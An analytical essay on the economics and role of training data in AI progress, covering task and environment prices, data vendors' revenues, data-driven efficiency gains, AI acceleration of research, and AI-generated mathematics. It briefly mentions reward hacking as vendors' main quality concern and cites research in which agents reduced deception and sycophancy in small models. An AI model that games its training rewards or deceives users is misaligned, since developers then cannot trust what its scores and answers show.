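Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, clear feedback. AI also seems to do better at safety research when results can be clearly measured. Models could barely choose between safety research proposals, but in experiments by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce measurable failures such as deception, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers.

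The choice of research problem is harder to test, because nobody knows how the rejected problems would have turned out. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' choices with what scientists later chose to work on. They gave the agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. Human papers rarely match one another closely, so the researchers used the overlap among them as a baseline. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was 26 percent of that baseline for cited literature and 18 percent for ideas.

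The agents often found the same problems as people, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Up to 17 times as many proposals didn't eliminate this difference, as one would expect if the agents share the same habits. A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that people missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who had written them, and the experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. However, the test included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the best current models may do better.

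Hall and Myers (2026) compared new models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In both fields, people still seem to be better at part of choosing a research direction, but the results differ on whether models are worse at finding a problem or at finding an approach to it.

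Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into checking whether an idea works, which better verifiers could help with, and deciding which ideas deserve checking. In research on making AI more capable, trying many ideas in small training runs can partly substitute for deciding which ones to check. Agents with mediocre taste would waste more runs, so replacing human judgment would take more compute. Research on whether a future system will deceive its developers has no measure equivalent to the results of those runs.

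Labs can train models' judgment on questions that experiments can settle quickly, and hope that it carries over to questions that they can't. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the project's researcher was unsure how much would carry over, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark spread easily to others. Claude Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal and the low scores on TASTE are compatible with poor transfer, but they come from different models and very different tests. Running the same models on both, before and after training on experiments with measurable results, would test transfer more directly.

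## What labs pay for human data and environments

Labs are spending more than ever on people to make training data, and most of the money goes to companies that hire experts or build environments. Labs would have little reason to spend it if AI could do all the work, so the spending is evidence about which parts AI hasn't taken over, though it can be interpreted in more than one way.

### What a task costs

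In interviews from early 2026, Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. For environments, a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If a lab built 500 tasks on the Slack copy, the copy would add $600 to the cost of each task.

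Most of what labs pay for a task probably goes toward people's time. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI labs, passes on 60 to 70 percent of its customers' payments to contractors and has paid them more than $85 an hour on average, according to Sacra's company profile, *Mercor*. At those rates, $200 buys a lab about an hour and a half of an expert's work, $2,000 buys about two days, and $20,000 buys about a month.

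A lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. Making the task takes the same work either way, so the premium presumably covers the vendor's lost sales. A high price can therefore reflect how many labs want a task as well as how hard it was to make.

The interviewees worried more about quality than price. Reward hacking was their main concern, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision to protect a task against it. It was also hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. One company's revenue was limited mainly by how fast it could expand production at the quality its customers required. A lab researcher complained that vendors often have AI write website clones that are too buggy to use.

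By contrast, Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs sees the experts themselves as the bottleneck. But his example was specialists in attacking AI systems, who are much rarer than accountants who could write a good accounting task.

### Why Mechanize expected prices to rise

A lab also has to pay for the compute to train on each task, which can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimated this compute cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025). They were writing for Mechanize, which sells environments and so gains if labs pay more for them.

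Their estimate starts from the length of an attempt. Attempts at the newest tasks then averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the length was growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, which xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model, because a lab that uses its chips for training can't use them to serve customers. They also assumed 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1:

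500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

Labs reuse tasks in several experiments and final training runs. If a lab uses a task five times, the compute for that task costs $2,400. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480 for all five uses. Mechanize based its advice on this figure, saying that labs in 2025 shouldn't spend much less than $500 on a task.

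The total depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts per task. The K2-Horizon team made between 8 and 128, which would put the total between $300 and $4,800. A lab's own cost per token is lower than the price it charges customers, and that cost is the relevant figure if the lab couldn't have sold all of its capacity.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a task and only $100 on the task itself wastes much of the compute. How much more a lab should pay for a task depends on how much more the model learns from it. Noronha and colleagues could generate a task for at most $5 and estimated that an expert would charge at least $500 for one. With $2,400 of compute added, the totals are $2,405 and $2,900, so the expert's task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 21 percent more from it. For a task that costs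 $2,000, the model would have to learn at least 83 percent more.

A lab can therefore have good reason to pay a hundred times as much for a task that is only moderately better, so high prices don't show that machine-made tasks are useless. If the compute cost fell to $240 per task, a model would have to learn three times as much from the expert's task as from the machine-made one for the expert's to be worth its price. Cheaper inference would favour machine-made tasks even if their quality stayed the same.

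### How the forecast turned out

Mechanize predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. The prices Barber and Denain collected about halfway through that year were mostly lower. Nobody seems to have published comparable prices since, so it's unclear whether the forecast came true by August 2026.

Mechanize also expected labs to move away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors and towards full-time experts who spend months on a project. The evidence on this is mixed. Demand for elaborate environments has grown. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI now need full replicas of business software for agents to practise in.

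But labs still generate tasks automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes pipelines that produce tens of thousands of coding tasks. One pipeline started with 450,000 code changes from public projects and kept 21,336 that it could turn into tasks with working tests. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

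The pipelines depend on code that people wrote for other purposes, and the supply of private code is limited. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to make environments from their code. Labs seem to be buying expensive tasks in fields where little such material exists and generating large numbers of tasks where it is plentiful.

### What the vendors earn

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and Mechanize's estimate of compute costs implies that training on them would cost another $2.4 billion. It isn't public whether Anthropic spent that much.

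Vendors' revenues give a better idea of actual spending. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

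Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Part of the money went to employees who sold shares, but Mercor hasn't disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

Other vendors have also grown quickly. Handshake, formerly a job site for graduates, began selling expert work to AI labs in 2025. The Information reported in spring 2026 that this business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, up from between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Surge had passed $1 billion in annual revenue without outside funding by mid-2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). Turing, which supplies software developers and scientists, tripled its revenue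 to $300 million, according to The Star (2025). Asplund (2026), in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, estimates revenues for several vendors. Robotics has its own suppliers, such as Maxinsights, which pays people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes (钛媒体, *对话Maxinsights*).

| Company | Revenue per year | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | October 2026 | Sacra (estimate) |
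| Scale | $1.5 billion | Probably before mid-2025 | Asplund (estimate) |
| Surge | $1.2 billion | April 2026 or earlier | Asplund (estimate) |
| Handshake (AI work only) | Nearly $1 billion | Spring 2026 | The Information |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | The Star |
| micro1 | $300 million | April 2026 | Asplund (estimate) |
| Maxinsights | $250 million | November 2026 | 钛媒体 |

Most of these figures are annualised (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve), so for a fast-growing company they exceed the past year's revenue. Scale's figure is probably too high now, because OpenAI and Google stopped buying from the company after Meta acquired a large stake in it.

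Much less is known about the revenues of companies that only build environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000 and others worth millions of dollars per quarter. One of these start-ups, Deeptune, raised $43 million and was part of Mercor about three months later.

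Valuations reflect investors' hopes more than current spending. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that the Chinese vendor had only $30 million in orders.

### Data spending beside compute

Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 at about $19 billion and conclude that compute spending far exceeds spending on environments. Mercor's revenue supports this. Its sales to model developers in the first half of 2026 came to about $560 million, or $1.1 billion at an annual rate. Even if OpenAI had been the only customer, that would equal 6 percent of its research compute spending.

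For Anthropic, by contrast, $1 billion is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI's breakdown gives for the company's research compute in 2025. The $1 billion was for a later period, when compute spending would have been higher, but it could easily have been more than a tenth of research compute spending in that period.

OpenAI probably spent well under $8.6 billion on data in 2025, though its accounts don't show the exact amount. TechSpot reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The remaining $8.6 billion also had to cover salaries, other computing suppliers and all other research and development costs.

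Getting tasks from experts can take a long time even if it makes up a small share of a lab's costs. According to Kourabi and Patel, contracts with experts typically last at least three months. If AI progress sped up fivefold, labs would make as much progress during a three-month contract as they now make in fifteen months, and the tasks could be out of date before the experts finished them.

### Why the totals are ambiguous

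High spending on data can mean that data is hard to get, or that it is so useful at its current price that labs buy a lot of it. Suppose one lab buys 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each and another buys 10,000 at $10,000 each. Both spend $100 million, but tasks are plentiful for the first lab and scarce for the second.

Low spending could have more than one cause too. A lab might spend 5 percent of its compute budget on data because more tasks would hardly improve its models, or because it wants ten times as many tasks but no vendor can supply them at the required quality. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the lab would get for another $100 million.

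There is some evidence of such a limit. One example is the company that could have earned more if it had been able to expand without lowering quality. In spring 2026, Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could vet them, so more money for production wouldn't have helped at that point.

On the other hand, vendors don't charge as if their product were extremely scarce. Asplund puts their gross margins at 30 to 40 percent and describes the service as a commodity, with customers able to switch vendors easily. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic deliberately works with many environment companies to keep prices down. But vendors' margins would also stay low if the experts were the scarce part, because the benefit would go to the experts as higher pay.

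AI labs can also buy some of the data that Reed describes as missing. Banks and law firms are unlikely to share their internal records, but Sacra explains that labs can hire these companies' former employees through Mercor. Maxinsights grew from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue within a year by recording housework that nobody had recorded on this scale before. Neither approach can supply data about events that haven't happened yet.

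Vendor revenue also reflects a biased sample of data work. Labs have no reason to pay a vendor for tasks they can generate themselves for a few dollars, so they mostly buy work that AI does badly. Even if AI produced 99 percent of a lab's tasks, the lab could still spend nearly all of its data budget on people to produce the remaining 1 percent.

### Prices and wages over time

The most informative number would be the price, year after year, of the same kind of task with the same difficulty and standard of checking. If AI were taking over the work, that price should fall quickly. Published prices can't show this because the tasks keep getting harder. A $1,000 task in 2027 might be much harder than a $1,000 task was in 2025.

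Copies of websites are the closest thing to a standard product. SemiAnalysis reported a price of about $20,000 in January 2026. The AI-built copies by Chae, Park and Ritter cost only $3.60 each, but their verifiers were often faulty. If labs are still paying thousands of dollars for copies of simple websites in a few years, such faults must be hard to fix. If the price has dropped to a few hundred dollars, AI can probably do most of the checking as well as the building.

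When inputs are poor substitutes for each other, as in the growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, the one that becomes relatively scarce takes a growing share of spending. Data's share of total cost would therefore also help show whether data is becoming scarce. Spending on the vendors in the table totals $6 billion to $7.5 billion a year, depending on how much business Scale still has. Older figures and Asplund's growth rates suggest it was about $3 billion in early 2025. It has therefore at least doubled, while OpenAI's research compute is projected to roughly double from 2025 to 2026.

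So data's share may have stayed about the same or risen somewhat. We can't conclude more than that because the calculation mixes figures from different dates, and some are too old to include recent growth. Individual companies' growth would overstate the growth in total spending, because some of it came from competitors. Mercor and Handshake gained customers from Scale, and Handshake gained more after hackers stole data from Mercor in March 2026 and Meta paused its contract with Mercor.

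Expert wages would help show whether people are the scarce input. Handshake says in a job advertisement that it pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people, or roughly $2,000 each. At Mercor's average hourly rate, that is 24 hours of work a month, so many could presumably do more. Mercor claims a network of more than five million experts, while Sacra counts just over 30,000 contractors active in a typical week. Many who signed up may be unsuitable, but these numbers aren't evidence of a general shortage of professionals.

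A rising average wage wouldn't prove that there was a bottleneck. If labs stop hiring people to label pictures and start hiring surgeons, average pay rises even if each group earns the same as before. The wages of one narrow group, such as experienced red teamers, would be better evidence. If their pay rose several times over while the supply of good tasks hardly changed, that would support McIntyre's account.

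### Work that moves inside the labs

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had been doing substantially more of this work in-house. This lets them avoid the vendor's margin, keep their training plans secret, and use their own staff's knowledge, especially for AI research tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has hired its own tutors from the beginning.

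A fall in vendors' revenues wouldn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced people, because labs could be hiring the vendors' contractors directly. The number of people doing the work would be a better indicator, especially compared with the number of usable tasks they produce. If a team of 100 makes ten times as many good tasks as it did a year earlier, AI is probably doing much of the work.

According to 茄子, Mercor has told investors that the share of its revenue from model developers will fall below a third by 2030, as sales to start-ups and large companies grow. It also expects its gross margin to reach 46 percent next year and 56 percent by 2030, which would leave a smaller share of revenue for contractors. The margin could rise because AI does more of the work, or because Mercor sells more software, such as Deeptune's copies of business applications, which cost little to sell again.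 These forecasts are meant to attract investors, so they are weak evidence either way.

### How much of the vendors' work AI does

In his November announcement, Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. The comparison leaves out pay for contractors, who write and grade most of the data, so it doesn't show that AI now does most of Mercor's work.

Mercor has a little over 400 full-time employees, by Sacra's count. If they earned $200,000 each on average (an invented figure), their salaries would come to $80 million a year and inference to $240 million. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of revenue, or about $2 billion a year at the October rate, so inference would cost about an eighth as much as the contractors. Some of the inference spending is for purposes other than making data. For example, Mercor uses AI to interview applicants, and Foody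 says the spending makes the company's own team better at its jobs.

Even an exact figure for inference spending wouldn't give AI's share of the work, because AI is so much cheaper than people. If a model drafts a task for $5 and an expert spends $500 worth of time correcting it, AI accounts for about 1 percent of the cost but may have written nearly all of the text. To measure AI's contribution, a vendor could have experts make some tasks with AI and some without, then compare the hours needed for tasks of equal quality.

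Some contractors already use AI without permission. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media investigation, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared a termination letter. Another said that "tons" of contractors had been caught in a group of thousands. These accounts don't establish a rate, and nobody knows how many contractors go undetected.

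Internal documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers to look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar. They also may not use software that claims to detect AI writing, which the documents call unreliable. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, which says its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

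The ban suggests that OpenAI and its vendors think human answers contain something that AI answers lack. OpenAI could get a model's opinion of a ChatGPT answer for much less than a contractor's wages. A contractor who copies a model's opinion gives OpenAI no independent check on its own model and may reinforce the biases that AI judges share.

But the dismissals show that some of the data labs buy as human work is partly machine-made, so payments to contractors overstate how much human judgment goes into training. Work that people do themselves can also be unreliable. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

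A lab could test whether the ban is worth enforcing by collecting one set of ratings from people it supervises closely and another from people who may use AI freely, then training a copy of the same model on each. If AI feedback worked as well for legal or medical answers as it did for summaries in the experiment by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, labs could save most of what they now pay people to rate those answers. If the supervised ratings produced a clearly better model, the difference would show how much labs gain by paying for human ratings.

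## How much of AI progress came from data, and how much of that work AI now does

Payments to vendors show that labs want human data, but they don't show how much their models have improved because of better data. Forecasters usually attribute part of AI progress to compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of that progress came from better data.

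### The case that better data drove the gains

Millidge compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. They have almost the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages. Millidge says Llama 2 is probably still better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody measures.

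The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and a bigger dataset takes more compute to train on. Millidge presents the argument as a judgment from experience, without detailed evidence.

In an explainer for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improved tenfold a year. That implies a gain of about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, so Ho suggests that better data and innovations whose benefits depend on scale both played a large part. Better data seems to explain the most recent progress more easily, because models had kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute.

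Ho's range for the yearly gain, from twofold to fiftyfold, is wide for several reasons. Labs often don't disclose training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to track progress for long. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all labs have equally good software at any time, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Labs also train their models to do well on benchmarks, so progress on other work may be slower. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that data explains the high estimates.

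Some of the apparent efficiency gain arises because estimates usually count only the compute used to train the model itself, and leave out the compute used to train any larger model that supplied its data. DistilBERT took 3 percent of its teacher's training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain. But training both models took 103 percent of the teacher's compute, so this approach saves compute only if a lab trains many small models from one teacher.

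### An experiment that separates data from design

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers picked one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The table shows how much less compute the 2025 versions needed to reach the same score.

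| What changed | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Training recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the gain from better text is about twice the gain from better recipes. The two gains overlap. If they were fully independent, they would multiply to 44, but the combined gain is 15. The researchers describe them as mostly independent because adding a text effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. The gap between 15 and 44 suggests either more overlap than that description implies or a lot of noise.

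The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 collection, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary web prose.

The largest training runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large models may benefit less from careful selection because they can absorb mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that large models would have to train on it dozens of times. And many design improvements matter because they stop large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small runs can't show.

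Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the gain to two innovations unrelated to data quality, which seems to contradict the newer experiment. But their largest gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which the newer experiment's 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used. They also ran no experiments on data, so their result doesn't show how much improvements in data helped.

### Why a large data share cuts both ways

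If better data drove progress, automated researchers may be able to continue it. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever works best.

However, most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and filtering can't take them past Davidson's human-quality ceiling. If the text had stopped improving in 2019, efficiency would have grown 1.24-fold a year instead of 1.57-fold, or about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Automated researchers who inherited a thoroughly filtered archive might start at roughly the slower rate, unless synthetic data, which the experiment didn't test, made up the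 difference.

Labs can keep adding data for later stages of training by paying experts and building environments. Millidge compares this to earlier expert systems, in which specialists turned their knowledge into program code. Millidge moved slightly towards longer timelines because the effort labs must put in suggests that models still lack a general ability to learn. But Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more, partly through reinforcement learning, and thought this might continue as the easy gains from data ran out.

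### Whether better environments cause a jump

In 2025, some people expected AI progress to leap ahead once labs replaced their crude reinforcement learning environments with good ones. Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, arguing that labs had been improving their environments all along, so the trend already included those improvements. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each seem huge to the people working on them, and progress would slow if new ones stopped coming. Moving staff to environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

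Greenblatt expected AI-built environments to have a gradual effect for a similar reason. Before AI can build good environments by itself, it can help people build mediocre ones, so there is no obvious point at which progress should jump. Greenblatt guessed that an engineer needs a few days to make a new class of good environments. To do that job mostly alone, an AI would have to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80 percent reliability, which was about three years away if the trend continued. Greenblatt accepted that AI systems could eventually accelerate progress by making their own training environments, but didn't expect a large effect on overall progress.

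Progress has sped up since then. The clearest measurement is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tracked Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other labs' models gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two possible reasons for the lower 1.4 figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

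Forecasts for software have also changed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI would succeed 90 percent of the time only on much shorter tasks, more like hours or days of human work.

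Greenblatt therefore seems to have been wrong to expect steady progress, at least at Anthropic, but the narrower claim about environments may still be right. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic attributed the jump in ability with its Claude Mythos Preview model to human research, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts, but wouldn't describe the advance. Better environments could be part of either explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether they are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

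### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8, or 1.74).

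Both of METR's numbers are uncertain, so the estimate is too. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI caused half of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.14. If it were 3 and AI caused 80 percent of it, the factor would be 2.4.

Even so, a 1.7-fold speed-up was far more than most forecasters expected. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other labour, compute and spending on data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

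Researchers must speed up by more than progress does. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast at first, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's 80 percent is too high. If AI makes researchers faster, a lab has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

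labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this to METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share, close to Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. The speed-up from AI would then be about 1.4 times. This lower figure is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips hardly grows, though one could still say that AI caused the whole increase, since it was the reason to buy the compute.

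None of these estimates separates work on data from other research. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, and Anthropic evidently got enough data to improve twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. It could have had AI make more of that data or paid people for it. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in roughly the same period, so the faster pace doesn't show that AI had replaced the people who make them.

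Lifland and colleagues now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. They base this on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in research skill gives the second half of 2027, while extending engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 using only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today. A data shortage that hasn't started yet wouldn't show up in any of these trends, and in the December 2025 version of the model they assumed that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

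### What automated researchers can already do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

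Because each failure was measurable, the agents could test whether an idea helped. Much of the work on training data is similar. Researchers change the mixture or the filter, train a small model, and compare scores. Agents that can do one kind of work can probably do a good deal of the other. Choosing between research proposals without running experiments, as in TASTE, is much harder for them.

Labs' own reports, such as those on K2-Horizon and DeepSeek's models, suggest that AI already does most of the writing in data pipelines by volume. People still supply much of the source material and handle problems that automated checks don't resolve. At Anthropic in spring 2026, they couldn't keep up.

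### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

If AI can remove the data bottleneck in any field, it should be able to in mathematics, because Lean can check a formal proof without human help. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the manuscripts as forming 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the problems.

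Human effort per result was small. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions for ten earlier results on long-standing problems cost about $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. That is the low end of what labs pay for a single training task, although the $2,000 may leave out attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

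A new proof that passes Lean is the kind of training data Davidson says labs will need, because no person could have supplied it beforehand. The average success rate of 9 percent is also within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted for a training task, though the average may include many problems that the model would never solve.

Checking still wasn't fully automatic. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent of the October papers came with proof code that Lean can check, leaving roughly 400 without it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If an expert needed two days (an invented figure) to check each of the 400, the work would take one person more than three years. OpenAI had already shown a way to avoid this expert checking with the ten earlier results. People wrote them up with the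 model's help, and then the model translated every argument into Lean.

The supply of problems depends more on people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI has tested its models on a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August 2025, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had gathered nearly 1,000 of them on a website. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine. Without that work, a model could produce a valid proof that answers a question Erdős didn't mean to ask.

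Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems depends on people in another way, because it includes only problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Their failure is good evidence that the problems are hard. The collection also excludes any problem whose solution a program can't verify, so even within mathematics, automatic checking covers only some of the questions people care about.

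OpenAI's 4,000 problems were about four times as many as Bloom had collected a year earlier. A lab that worked at this scale every few months could get through the well-known open problems quickly, although mathematicians keep posing new ones. Models could also pose their own problems for training. These must be clearly stated, hard but not impossible, and useful for learning to solve other problems, but they don't have to interest mathematicians. Lean can check the proofs, and the model's success rate indicates the difficulty, but only further training and testing can show whether practicing on these problems helps the model solve others.

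Mathematics had an advantage over most other work because mathematicians had already spent decades writing down precise questions they couldn't answer, along with much of the theory needed to answer them. Accountants and nurses have no comparable list of unsolved problems with answers that a program can check, so a lab would have to write the problems and find a way to check the answers before it could train models on them.
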